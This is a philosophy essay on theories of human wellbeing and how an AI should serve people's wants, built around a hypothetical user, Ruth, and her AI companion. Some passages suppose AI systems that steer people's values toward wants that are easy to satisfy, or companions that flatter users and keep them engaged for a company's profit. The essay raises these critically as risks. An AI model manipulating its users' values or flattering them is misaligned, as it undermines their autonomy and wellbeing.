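In a 1994 paper, the philosopher David Sobel disputed the idea that a fully informed person could rank all the lives open to her. He argued that she can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave her unable to experience another as someone who normally lives it would. For example, a woman who has lived in a city cannot find out what village life is like for someone who has never left the village.

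An ideal advisor could live every life in turn, but the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would help, since remembering a village life among a thousand others is very different from living it. The advisor's judgements might change from one moment to the next and conflict with each other, or the process might drive her mad. She might even decide that her ordinary self is so limited that it would be better off dead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying worry, that the limits these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

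Rosati reached a similar conclusion by considering what makes someone a particular person. A person's character shapes what strikes her about a life, and nobody's character lets her appreciate everything that every life offers. If the advisor loses Ruth's character in order to appreciate every life, it is unclear why her advice should count as Ruth's.

Loeb objected that a human being would need many lifetimes to learn enough. Limiting the advisor to the science of the person's own day would avoid this, but then what was good for someone would depend on when they lived.

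*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by Gwern, replies that Sobel assumes the advisor must never make a mistake, a standard no ethical theory could meet in every conceivable case. If we allow mistakes, an advisor with incomplete information can still be useful. Stephen Campbell suggested comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, much as we do with ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa argued that someone can know what a life is like, and judge it, without adopting the outlook of the person living it. Murphy pointed out that a theory that requires less information might avoid the objection altogether.

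Partial idealisation of this kind is the best reply, and it is enough for Lonnie and Fred, who each lack one fact. It helps Ruth less. Having children would probably change what she cares about, so even a modestly informed Ruth has to compare lives that would give her different values. A parliament of her possible selves could vote on the choice, but someone would have to decide how many seats to give the selves who had children.

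### The way the facts arrive

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman objects that the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how he represents them. The professor might read about the Los Angeles traffic in a table of average journey times or imagine sitting in it every morning. Both can be accurate but may leave him with different preferences. Brandt asks for the most vivid presentation, but pictures, words and numbers are vivid in different ways, and facts and logic don't determine which to use.

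A defender could present the facts in many ways and count only the preferences that stay the same each time. If the professor still wants to move after seeing the table, the photographs and a diary of someone's daily drive, the objection is much weaker. If his preference keeps changing, neither job is clearly better for him. Railton accepts such ties, saying that they make a person's good plural but not mysterious. An AI advising the professor would still have to decide what to show him first.

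### Why idealise at all?

Suppose things are good for Ruth because she wants them. David Enoch, in an objection that *Against utilitarianism* quotes at length, asks why we should then correct her wants before relying on them. We make sure a watch's batteries are charged because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct, and we would have no reason to charge the batteries. If we correct Ruth's wants because they might miss what is really good for her, then her good seems to be independent of her wants after all.

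Sobel, who came to defend theories that base a person's good on her wants, answered Enoch in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), arguing that information lets a person's attitude respond to what an option is actually like. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A only because he is wrong about what is in it. Correcting his belief helps him get what he wanted all along. Railton could answer differently, because he treats the informed self as a kind of instrument that tracks facts about the actual person. Enoch could still ask why those facts, and not others, make up her good.

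Both answers work better for supplying missing facts than for the larger changes Yudkowsky imagines, such as making people cleverer or kinder. He tries to address this by including only changes that people would want. If Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred, removing it respects something he already wants. This is a fair reply to Enoch, but the result then depends on how people now want to change, and they want to change in different ways.

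### Values that technology can change

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes about alignment, has described a problem with any system that learns what people value and then acts on it. Suppose people want X, and a superintelligence gives them X. Partly through its influence, they come to want Y, and it gives them Y. People are satisfied at every stage, and the system is working as intended, but it has helped shape the wants it satisfies. It may have a reason to lead people towards wants that are simple and easy to satisfy. Dearnaley compares this to steering by compass in a vehicle that is itself magnetic, which might go round in small circles.

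Designers could tell the system not to influence anyone's values, but even chess programs have changed how people think about chess. They could set the standard by what people valued just before superintelligence arrived. But those people would have had little experience of genetic engineering or of uploading their minds to computers, so their opinions about such things would be naive. The system could instead estimate what people would value in a world that had never built AI, but nobody can survey that world, and people who chose to ban AI would probably be unusually cautious. Averaging people's values over a long period would slow the drift in the standard but not stop it.

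CEV seems suited to the problem because it is based on how people would develop. But predicting how people would mature together means predicting how a whole culture would change, and small disturbances in a culture can grow, as they do in the weather. The prediction would also have to include everything the AI systems went on to discover. Genetic engineering and brain implants would widen the range of possible values far beyond what upbringing and persuasion can produce.

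The order of events matters too. Let v stand for Ruth's values at 30, f for the effect of learning what parenthood is like, and g for the effect of five years with an AI companion. The extrapolation gives a single answer only if

f(g(v)) = g(f(v))

and there is little reason to expect that. If she learned about parenthood first, she might see the companion as a distraction from having a family. After five years with the companion, the same facts about sleepless nights might put her off. Railton noticed this difficulty in a footnote. He thought we could build up to a fully informed person through a series of small changes in belief, if their order made no difference in the end, and he called this a big "if".

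One response is to limit how far people's wants are extrapolated. A participant in an online discussion of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) guessed that the direction of extrapolation would be fairly stable for somebody twice as clever, with ten times as long to think and ten times as much information, even if the results diverged at the limit. Another participant thought that if people would love many different futures, choosing one of those at random would be a very good outcome. But technology can also change the people who do the judging. Dearnaley imagines a humanity that spends nearly all its time in virtual reality and approves of doing so, although most people today would be appalled. He proposes anchoring the choice partly in the tastes that evolution gave humans.

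### Would reflection bring people together?

Railton's account doesn't require people to agree, since clear fluids can be good for Lonnie and milk for someone else. But an AI that acts for everyone needs some agreement. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, concludes that even in fairly good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to come to share an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

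People already agree that health and wealth are valuable, but both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who care about pleasure and people who care about satisfying preferences will want to use them differently. People have also done very little reflecting so far, and views that are close now could end up very far apart after much more reflection.

Superintelligent advisors could correct everyone's factual mistakes and expose bad reasoning, but they could not tell people how much weight to give their intuitions against a simpler theory, or how much to let reflection change their present views. If no method of reflection is objectively correct, each person will use the one they prefer. People may also ignore the conclusions they would reach. A man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that after centuries of ethical thought he would give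 the money to strangers, and still buy the present.

This counts more against using CEV to choose what to aim for than against using it to rule out harms. Forethought is considering a demanding goal, a future that achieves most of the value it could. People who disagree about that goal may still agree that nobody should poison them. They could also compromise. If most people wanted a conventional utopia and a minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies.

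Population is harder to divide up while everyone lives on one planet. Forethought suggests that the shift to smaller families may have been an enormous loss under total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing. If American women had never averaged fewer than four births each, the country would have over a billion people today. Someone who accepts the same figures but cares only about how well actual people's lives go may see no loss in those missing births.

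### What an informed Ruth would want

Suppose we give Ruth at 30 all the relevant facts and change nothing else about her. She learns how quickly her chances of conceiving will fall in her late thirties, how many evenings the companion will take up, and that she will be content at 45 with or without children. She has always wanted to raise a child, for reasons other than her own contentment. The informed Ruth would therefore want the actual Ruth to keep to her plan and spend fewer evenings at home.

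Suppose we also give her the experience of both lives, because descriptions of parenthood leave out too much. She remembers fifteen years as a mother and then fifteen years of free evenings. Those memories have changed her, and raising a child now seems to her one of several good ways to live. She would tell the actual Ruth to drop the plan if it stopped appealing to her. If she had lived the two lives in the opposite order, she might have found it unbearable to give up children she had come to love.

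Both procedures are reasonable ways of informing someone. One keeps Ruth recognisably herself, and the other gives her knowledge that may be impossible to get any other way. They lead to different conclusions about whether she should keep her wish for children. Asking what an informed Ruth would want doesn't help us choose between them, because each procedure produces an informed Ruth.

Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, would reject both answers. He argues that how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while leading it, and that her preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for her. If Ruth would feel equally good about either life while living it, neither is better for her. This view avoids having to choose an advisor, but it relies on her contentment at 45, which might be an adaptive preference.

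The two informed Ruths would probably agree that the actual Ruth shouldn't let the time for deciding about children pass unnoticed. The companion should therefore raise the subject while she can still decide, as Mill would also have wished. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a short-distance extrapolation. Cutting her evenings short against her wishes would require much more confidence about what she would want. Yudkowsky recommends keeping options open when the answer is unclear, but Ruth will eventually lose the option of having children even if nobody acts, so a companion that waited until it was certain would in practice have decided for childlessness.

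An AI following CEV might find enough agreement across the population to prevent a collapse or a famine. It would be much less likely to find agreement on a particular birth rate, so it would have no mandate to nudge everyone towards replacement fertility. The answer could also depend on whose wishes it extrapolated. Arbital includes only people alive now, on the grounds that if future people ought to count, the living would decide to count them after enough reflection. A commenter on the page replied that someone with many children might want weight given to future generations, just as a rich person might want weight given to wealth.

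## The case for objective goods and for fair agreement on them

Defenders of expressed wants and defenders of informed preferences both judge Ruth's life by what she wants or would want. Objective list theorists hold instead that certain things make a life better even for someone who does not want them and would not come to want them after any amount of reflection. Their lists usually include health, knowledge, close relationships and control over one's own life.

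Suppose two men enjoy their lives equally and get everything they want. One has real friends, while the other has colleagues who pretend to like him because he is useful, and he has never cared whether anyone's affection for him is genuine. A hedonist and a desire theorist both have to say that the two lives are equally good, but an objective list theorist can say that the first man is better off. The objective list theorist can also explain why the mathematician who counts blades of grass seems to be wasting her life, since she gets what she most wants but misses nearly everything else worth having.

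The legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), listed seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Other philosophers include pleasure, so a list theorist can agree that it matters whether Ruth enjoys her evenings. List theorists usually defend an item by describing a life that lacks it and asking whether that life seems worse. Critics complain that this produces a set of intuitions without explaining what the items have in common, but hedonists can't explain why pleasure is good either.

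Railton raised a more serious problem. He thought it odd to call something good for a person if it could never appeal to her, even when she was fully informed and thinking clearly. Friendship, for example, may do nothing for a hermit who finds company boring. Some theorists respond by combining the two ideas, so that friendship is good for someone only if she also enjoys or values it. This avoids the problem with the hermit, but it also implies that people who stopped caring about something because they could never have it are missing nothing good. Cases like theirs are the main argument for objective goods.

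### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference, because the fox's opinion of the grapes depends on whether he can get them, although he doesn't notice this. Elster doubted that a just society could aim simply at satisfying people's wants if those wants had already shrunk to fit what people had. He objected to changes that happen without the person's knowledge, but not to deliberately learning to like what is available, as a Stoic might.

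Elster also suggested a way to tell this kind of adaptation from learning. Someone who has only resigned herself tends to want the thing again once she can have it, while someone who has learned from experience usually does not. Suppose a new treatment made pregnancy easy at 45. If Ruth then wanted a child again, her contentment was probably resignation, but if she still didn't want one, she had more likely changed her mind. An AI companion can't run this test, though it could ask her to imagine it.

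The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was interested in people with far less than Ruth. According to the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, he rejected any view of wellbeing on which a contented slave or an oppressed housewife is leading a good life. One of his examples is a survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers (48.5 percent) described their health as bad or indifferent, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had come to expect so little that they no longer saw their condition as something to complain about, not that they were healthier. In a later article he compared Indian states, using life expectancy as an independent check on reported illness. People in Kerala lived longest and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported the least.

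The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. The kiln gave women heavier work than men, paid them less and never promoted them. Jayamma accepted this as how things were and did not protest. Nussbaum also describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about it until a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation. They then began to demand water and electricity.

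These cases show that contentment can be poor evidence of wellbeing, but they are less decisive about whether wellbeing consists in something other than getting what one wants. The widows presumably wanted to be healthy, whatever they told the survey. The women in Andhra Pradesh wanted clean water as soon as they learned that they could ask for it, as someone who defines wellbeing by informed preferences would predict. To refute that definition, a list theorist needs a case in which a woman knows all the alternatives, has thought them over, and still does not want to be well fed or safe from violence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new ones are no more informed or rational than the old. That is a reason to distrust the new preferences, but it doesn't show that any of them would survive full information and reflection.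 If one did, many people would still say that the woman's life lacked something, and others would object that this is just a refusal to believe her.

Appealing to adaptive preferences also risks arguing in a circle. A short boy who stops wanting to play professional basketball has adapted to what he can get, and nobody worries about him. We worry about Jayamma because fair pay matters more than basketball, but this means we rely on a view about what matters before we judge her preference to be a problem. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum’s Adaptive Preferences*, observes that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of the concept, although it is important to her theory. The concept is better suited to casting doubt on reported contentment than to proving that any particular item belongs on a list of objective goods. In Ruth's case, it gives a reason to ask how she became content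 and what her options were, perhaps including whether she lowered the number of children she hoped for as her chances shrank.

### Capabilities

A list of goods could easily be used to justify telling people how to live. Sen and Nussbaum avoid this by listing opportunities. In *The Capability Approach*, Robeyns and Byskov (2025) define capabilities as the things people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting married or travelling. Functionings are the capabilities they have actually used. Someone who fasts for religious reasons and someone who is starving may eat equally little, so they have the same functioning, but their capabilities differ because only the person fasting could choose to eat. Income is not a good measure of capability, because a disabled person may need much more money than her neighbour to do the same things.

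Sen did not publish a fixed list of capabilities because he preferred to let each society work out its own through public debate. Nussbaum named ten central capabilities, including bodily health, imagination and thought, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's environment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she derived them from the requirements of human dignity and wanted national constitutions to guarantee everyone a threshold level of each. She generally wanted governments to make sure adults had these opportunities and let them decide whether to use them. Children are an exception because a child who is free to skip school may grow into an adult with few choices.

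Critics have questioned what counts as a capability. Bernard Williams asked whether a new brand of washing powder gives shoppers a new one. He also pointed out that being able to do each of two things differs from being able to do both. Ruth could spend any one evening either meeting people or with the companion, but she could not give every evening to the companion and also have much chance of starting a family. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports Alison Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. That worry is fair when a professor at an American university draws up a list of capabilities for brick carriers in Kerala. But leaving the choice to the brick carriers brings back the problem of adaptation, as Robeyns acknowledges in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. If people choose the list according to what they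 want, it will reflect whatever is wrong with their wants.

Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes choice in matters of reproduction but not parenthood. On her view, Ruth's life need not be worse for having no children if she had a real opportunity to have them. A companion built on this view would tell her early how quickly fertility declines and would be easy to stop using. It would also ask what was keeping her from having children. If Ruth could not afford a flat with a second bedroom, the companion was hardly the main obstacle, and a government that cared about capabilities would start with housing. The government would have no reason to press people to have children if they had the opportunity and declined it, even if the population were shrinking.

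### Preferences as evidence

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, takes a position between the two sides. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, he defends much of what economists do with preferences but criticises attempts to define welfare by them. He thinks preferences are often good evidence of what makes people's lives go well, but are never what a good life consists in. He can therefore easily answer David Enoch's question about why anyone should correct a person's wants before relying on them, because on his view wants, like the watch in Enoch's example, are useful because they track something else.

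A person's preferences are good evidence of what is good for her only if she is judging her own interests, knows the relevant facts, and is reasonably good at judging. A mother who goes hungry so that her child can eat is not judging her own interests, because she prefers an outcome that is worse for her. Harsanyi's patient with pneumonia doesn't know the relevant facts. The widows in Singur, if Sen was right about them, were not good judges of their own interests.

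These conditions are useful for AI because developers often collect one kind of preference and use it as evidence of another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are decent evidence of what they would enjoy but very poor evidence of whether such a model ought to exist, since nobody asked them to consider the writers. Similarly, Ruth rated her companion highly each evening, but each rating covered only that evening. Her ratings fail the first condition if someone uses them to judge the whole course of her life.

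Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, objects that Hausman gives no more support to preference-based measures than to any others. A policymaker could also use life satisfaction questionnaires or health data. The choice matters mainly when the measures disagree, and Hausman gives her no reason to trust one over the rest in those cases.

The measures conflict in Ruth's case. Her plan at 30 suggests that she would be better off with children, while her evening ratings and her contentment at 45 suggest the opposite. Her plan is also weak evidence, because she had never been a parent. To find out which of the three is most reliable, we would have to compare them with how well her life actually went, and Hausman offers no theory of what it is for a life to go well. We know from everyday experience that pneumonia is bad for a man, but not whether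 Ruth would have been better off with two children. Her companion should therefore not rely heavily on any one of these measures, least of all the one that is easiest to collect.

### Positive alignment

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should aim directly at human flourishing. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, though they write in a personal capacity. The researchers call most existing alignment work "negative" because it tries to stop AI systems from doing harm. A system could pass every safety test and still flatter its users or distract them for years. They compare this focus on preventing harm to psychology for much of the twentieth century, when psychologists studied mental illness and had little to say about living well.

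Laukkonen and colleagues define a positively aligned system as one that remains safe and cooperative and also actively supports flourishing. They add perfectionism to the usual three families of wellbeing theories. Perfectionists think a good life consists in developing human capacities, such as courage or practical wisdom, and exercising them well. Laukkonen and colleagues do not choose among the four families. They expect the elements to support each other, as when someone develops the patience to finish something worth doing and then enjoys having done it.

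The technical proposals cover all of training. Developers now mostly filter bad material out of the training data, but they would also add more examples of thoughtful and considerate conversation. A system's long-term memory would distinguish a user's lasting projects from her impulses and could give the projects priority. Developers would also follow users over months or years to see whether the system had helped them grow or made them dependent. Most existing tests of this kind consist of single questions and answers, which can't reveal dependence. Because long-term studies delay results, the researchers suggest short-term signs that might predict them, such as whether a user can later do a task without help.

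They think a company can choose which goods to promote by starting from values that recur across many cultures: physical and psychological safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life, and taking part in a moral community. They admit that some political and cultural traditions rank certain values below collective stability, ideological purity or the authority of institutions. Beyond that, they want users and communities to choose. For example, a parent could buy a package of values for homeschooling from an educational charity and run it on top of a general model. Citizens' assemblies could write principles, and groups that disliked the result could leave and write their own. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow core socialist values.

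Under this proposal, Ruth could have told the companion at 30 that she wanted children and asked it to hold her to that. The companion would then have had good reason to cut an evening short and suggest that she go out. Laukkonen and colleagues call this consented guidance and contrast it with technocratic imposition, in which somebody else sets her goals. It is a good answer for the many people who would give such an instruction. But Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when, without that instruction, a system may resist what Ruth asks for now for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to decide.

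User choice also weakens the argument for a list of objective goods. A woman in Jayamma's position might choose a system that helps her accept her wages. A lonely man might choose the companion that flatters him most, and a competitive market would supply it. Laukkonen and colleagues can prevent such choices only by making some values compulsory in the underlying model. They seem to accept this, since they want to anchor systems to values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism. They also concede that where values directly conflict, designing an AI unavoidably means making a moral choice.

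### Who writes the list?

Finnis and Nussbaum disagree on a point that matters for Ruth. Finnis thought that having children might belong under the basic good of life, and he later added marriage to his list. Nussbaum lists the freedom to choose whether to have children. A companion trained on Finnis's goods would treat Ruth's childlessness as a loss, though perhaps one that her other activities made up for, while a companion trained on Nussbaum's would not. They might also disagree about Ruth's evenings with the chatbot, because friendship is usually between two people who care about each other, and it is unclear whether a chatbot can be a friend in that sense.

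A list theorist may reply that disagreement doesn't show there is no right answer. People disagree about diet too, and some of them are wrong. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the list is a matter of taste, but a company that serves a large part of humanity also has to explain why its list should apply to people who reject it. Being right would not be enough, just as a doctor who is right that a patient needs an operation still needs the patient's consent.

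Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, consider three methods that might provide an answer: asking large crowds, training on human ratings, and training a model to follow written principles. They conclude that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives us good enough reason to believe that the system's morally controversial outputs are correct, or makes those outputs politically legitimate.

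Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked about a thousand people, chosen to resemble the population, to draft a constitution, or set of principles, for a language model. The trained model showed less social bias and did as well as before on standard tests. That is encouraging, but people who agree that a model should not insult anyone can still disagree about whether it should mention children to a 33-year-old woman.

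### Agreement on roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop looking for a measure of wellbeing and instead judge each AI system by the standards of its social role. A tutor should meet the standards of good teaching, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They think developers already work this way without saying so. When people who rate answers for RLHF decide whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they are judging how well the system performs its role, and they seldom report what they personally want.

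They suggest some features of an ideal general assistant. It does not assume that it knows what a person wants, or that her preference in one setting carries over to another. It recognises when a choice is hard because neither option is better, and helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know the answer. It pays attention to the values behind her requests, which may take priority over the requests themselves, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It avoids harming other people on her behalf.

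This gives plausible advice about Ruth. Whether to have children is a clear example of a hard choice, so the system should raise the subject and stay neutral about the answer. But Ruth was using a companion, not an assistant, and people may want different things from the two. We expect a friend to ask awkward questions that would be impertinent from a secretary. Somebody has to decide which standard applies, and a company that profits when users spend long evenings with its companion should not decide alone.

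Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. Drivers who disagree about religion, for example, can agree to stop at red lights. Negotiation also does not require any developer to be unusually benevolent, since each party gains something. Where negotiation is impractical, a system could follow the norms that people would have agreed to. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, discuss a version in which an AI uses shortcuts to approximate such an agreement, and suggest basing it on impartial deliberation.

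General principles may still leave a lot undecided. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* examined teams that OpenAI had funded to gather public input. It notes that most aimed to produce general principles for an AI to follow, and that it is often unclear whether a system is upholding a principle or what it should do when two conflict. "Respect autonomy" and "care about the user's long-term wellbeing" would both win wide support, but they conflict in everyday situations like Ruth's.

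### Claims

Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral differences, rather than to identify true moral principles. He and Geoff Keeling develop this idea in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that two popular targets for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, are incomplete because they give too little guidance when a system affects several parties in different settings. They also think the usual arguments for these targets are of the wrong kind. People who hold different beliefs about value are owed a justification for what an AI does to them, and the fact that it follows its user's intentions does not justify its actions to anyone else. Gabriel and Keeling propose that the right principles are those that a fair process produces.

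To make such a process fair, John Rawls proposed that people choose principles for a society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would hold in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023) tested this on about 2,500 people in five studies. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who did not know their own position were more likely to tell it to help the worst-off member first, and more likely to keep to their choice later, when they knew their position and might have gained by switching. This is evidence that the veil can make people more impartial. But the participants already knew what the assistant was distributing and that more of it was better, whereas people who disagree about the good life have no such shared measure.

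A related difficulty is how a fair process should weigh the "claims" in Gabriel and Keeling's subtitle. Ruth has a claim to decide how she spends her evenings. Her companion's maker has a claim to run a business, and her neighbours may have a claim that the product not damage the society they share. The AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Ruth's claim to honest information about her fertility surely outweighs the company's claim to another hour of her attention, because having children, or deciding not to, matters far more to a life than an hour's revenue matters to a company. That is a judgement about what is good for people, so those who run the procedure still need some of the goods they hoped to leave out. They may need only a short list that most people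 would accept.

### Who takes part?

Fair procedures help with one part of the population problem. An assembly could consider the size of the next generation, which neither Ruth nor a system serving her alone has any reason to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that disagreement matters little where a system places hardly any burden on other people, because everyone can then run their own. Ruth's evenings place hardly any burden on others, but twenty million people's evenings might if they lower the birth rate. Because the norms can cover a whole class of systems, an assembly could set standards for companions in general, perhaps requiring them to ask about long-term plans once a year, and nobody would have to decide that Ruth in particular was living badly.

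Earlier decisions about having children affect who sits in the assembly. Suppose it has 100 seats, filled by lot from three generations of adults. If the population is stable and we ignore deaths, each generation gets about 33 seats. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is about 71 percent as large as the one before, so the oldest gets 45 seats, the middle one 32 and the youngest 23. The oldest members might vote for more births, so that they have people to care for them, or against, because they resent paying for other people's children. The organisers could give each generation equal seats, but they would need a reason before the assembly met, so the assembly could not supply it.

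People not yet born cannot take part in an agreement. A designer can ask what they would accept, but how many of them there will be depends on the decision itself. A veil of ignorance has the same problem. Someone who knows she will exist may be happy with a small, comfortable population, while someone who might never exist has a reason to prefer a large one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues end by saying that if AI is to follow standards we would endorse, we had better make sure that a "we" exists to endorse them. They are thinking of political institutions, and for most disputes about AI that is the right concern. An assembly of living people could fairly decide whether Ruth's companion should mention children when she is 33. But if it decided whether companions should nudge everyone towards replacement fertility, only the living would take part, and even a fair discussion would not ensure that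 they had counted everyone they should.

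## The case for judging wants by outcomes that can last

A village that catches fish faster than its lake can restock will eat well for a few years and then go hungry. Asking the villagers what they want for dinner, or watching what they eat, will not reveal this. Some people conclude that an AI system should aim at a sustainable outcome, meaning one that people can maintain over generations. On this view, it should not aim at a want that people can satisfy only for a short time, or whose satisfaction would end the group that has it.

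This approach takes account of people not yet born without anyone guessing their wishes, because they will need something to live on whatever they want. But its supporters disagree about what has to last. It could be the stock of fish, the villagers' standard of living, the size of their population, or the customs that make them a village.

### Wants that no longer fit

In December 2025, Roger Dearnaley proposed using evolutionary psychology to define human values. He thought coherent extrapolated volition was too vague a starting point for a research programme.

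Dearnaley regards an AI system as a tool in the same sense as a beaver's dam. Biologists count the dam as part of the beaver's "extended phenotype", meaning the effects its genes have outside its body. Natural selection shapes dams to benefit beavers, and a dam has no offspring or interests of its own. Dearnaley argues that a well-designed AI system likewise serves people. He takes "people" to mean everybody, because humans live in groups much larger than a family and have an evolved sense of fairness.

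Human values are then the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. Dearnaley's examples include a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures of about 24°C, as well as the compromises that let people live together. Someone may want all the money in the town's banks, but she has also evolved to accept that most of it isn't hers. Where people's moral intuitions differ, the definition leaves the decision to each society. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology is still plausible stories that are hard to test. He thinks AI systems could help make it a mature science, and that this would be easier than settling moral philosophy.

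An evolutionary account can also explain how wants go wrong. Humans evolved as hunter-gatherers, for whom a strong taste for sugar and fat was useful. In a city full of cheap food, the same taste gives people diabetes and heart disease. Evolutionary psychologists call this a mismatch. Dearnaley expects an AI that studied human values to notice such cases and consider what to do about them. It could serve the values people have and let them die from overeating, or serve the values they would have if they had evolved for modern life. It could also look for a compromise, or invent better weight-loss drugs so that the taste did less harm.

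He concedes that evolutionary theory can't be used to choose between these, because its predictions are best when a species has settled into its environment, and humans have not. So he looks at what societies already do. They leave people alone when little is at stake, and as the stakes rise they turn to warning labels, nagging and social pressure, which most people say they want. His answer is close to Yudkowsky's, except that the AI should also imagine that people "were more evolved", though perhaps only somewhat more.

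Ruth's evenings look like an evolutionary mismatch. For most of human history, people who enjoyed company had to get it from other people, and people who enjoyed sex were likely to have children, whether or not they wanted any. A companion app provides company without another person, much as contraception allows sex without pregnancy. But it is hard to say what a better adapted Ruth would want. If "better adapted" just means leaving more descendants, she would want to donate her eggs as often as a clinic allowed.

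Hardly anyone wants to spread their genes as widely as possible. *So aren't humans "aligned" with natural selection after all?*, from the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people compete much harder for promotions and university places than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, which have to pay their donors. It also describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with machinery that prevents every illness. Once the treatment was cheap and reliable, most parents would probably want it for their children, even though it would end their genetic line. Natural selection produced parental love because that love spread genes, but parents care about their children rather than about spreading genes.

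Dearnaley doesn't recommend maximising descendants, and he wants the AI to discuss its answer with people. But then people decide, through their own reflection, how much "more evolved" they should imagine themselves. In practice, his proposal is a version of the informed-preference view with a better theory of why people make mistakes.

### Cultures that drift

The economist Robin Hanson has a similar worry about whole cultures, which *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* explains. Evolution between species has done more to produce well-adapted creatures than evolution within them, and he thinks the same is true of cultures. Cultures with harmful customs used to lose out to their neighbours. This selection works only if there are many cultures and some of them fail.

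According to Hanson, national cultures replaced hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and a single elite culture now dominates most of the world. Cultures rarely die now because of wealth, health and peace. Yet their values change quickly, partly because people admire activists who change them for reasons that have little to do with survival. If values change fast and nothing removes the harmful changes, they will tend to drift away from whatever helped the culture survive. Hanson sees falling birth rates as a result of this drift.

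In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that anyone who hopes to achieve something through her descendants needs them to exist, and that "maladaptive lineages go away". This is his answer to someone who would rather keep her values than have the most descendants. It is his best point, because it doesn't assume that whatever survives is good. A person who cares about open inquiry, for example, has a reason to want the cultures that practise it to last.

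Suppose 99 percent of people average 1.5 births per woman, while the other 1 percent belong to a religious group that doubles every generation. If nobody switches groups, the religious group will become the majority within five generations. Hanson compares this growth to that of the early Christians, who took over the Roman Empire after three centuries of steady doubling. He expects the winners to become rich and peaceful, and then to drift too.

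But people do move from one culture to another. Universities have spread open inquiry for centuries mainly by teaching other people's children, so a culture with few births can survive if it attracts enough recruits, although somebody still has to have the children. Hanson thinks the problem is very hard to solve. One remedy would be to restore stronger selection between cultures, but that would mean letting more of them fail, and few people would want an AI to work towards that.

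### Evolution as a guide to value

Dearnaley and Hanson both use evolution to criticise what people want now. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that evolution gives us reason to distrust our values altogether. By analogy, suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

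The philosopher Sharon Street's evolutionary debunking argument is that natural selection strongly influenced our values, and that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce. Parents who thought their own children mattered more than strangers left more descendants, whether or not they were right.

Some of these arguments cover every moral belief. If one of those succeeded, a designer could not trust any values they gave an AI, or any method of correcting those values. Other arguments are narrower. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. If they are right, the evolved values that Dearnaley wants an AI to serve include some of people's least reliable ones.

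Dearnaley can reply that he never claimed evolved values were true. He doesn't believe in moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, and only wants a target that nearly everybody can accept. Street also concluded that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. That reply is fair, but it weakens the case for correcting wants that have stopped being adaptive. If people's attitudes determine what matters, an attitude that leads to small families has as much authority as one that leads to large ones.

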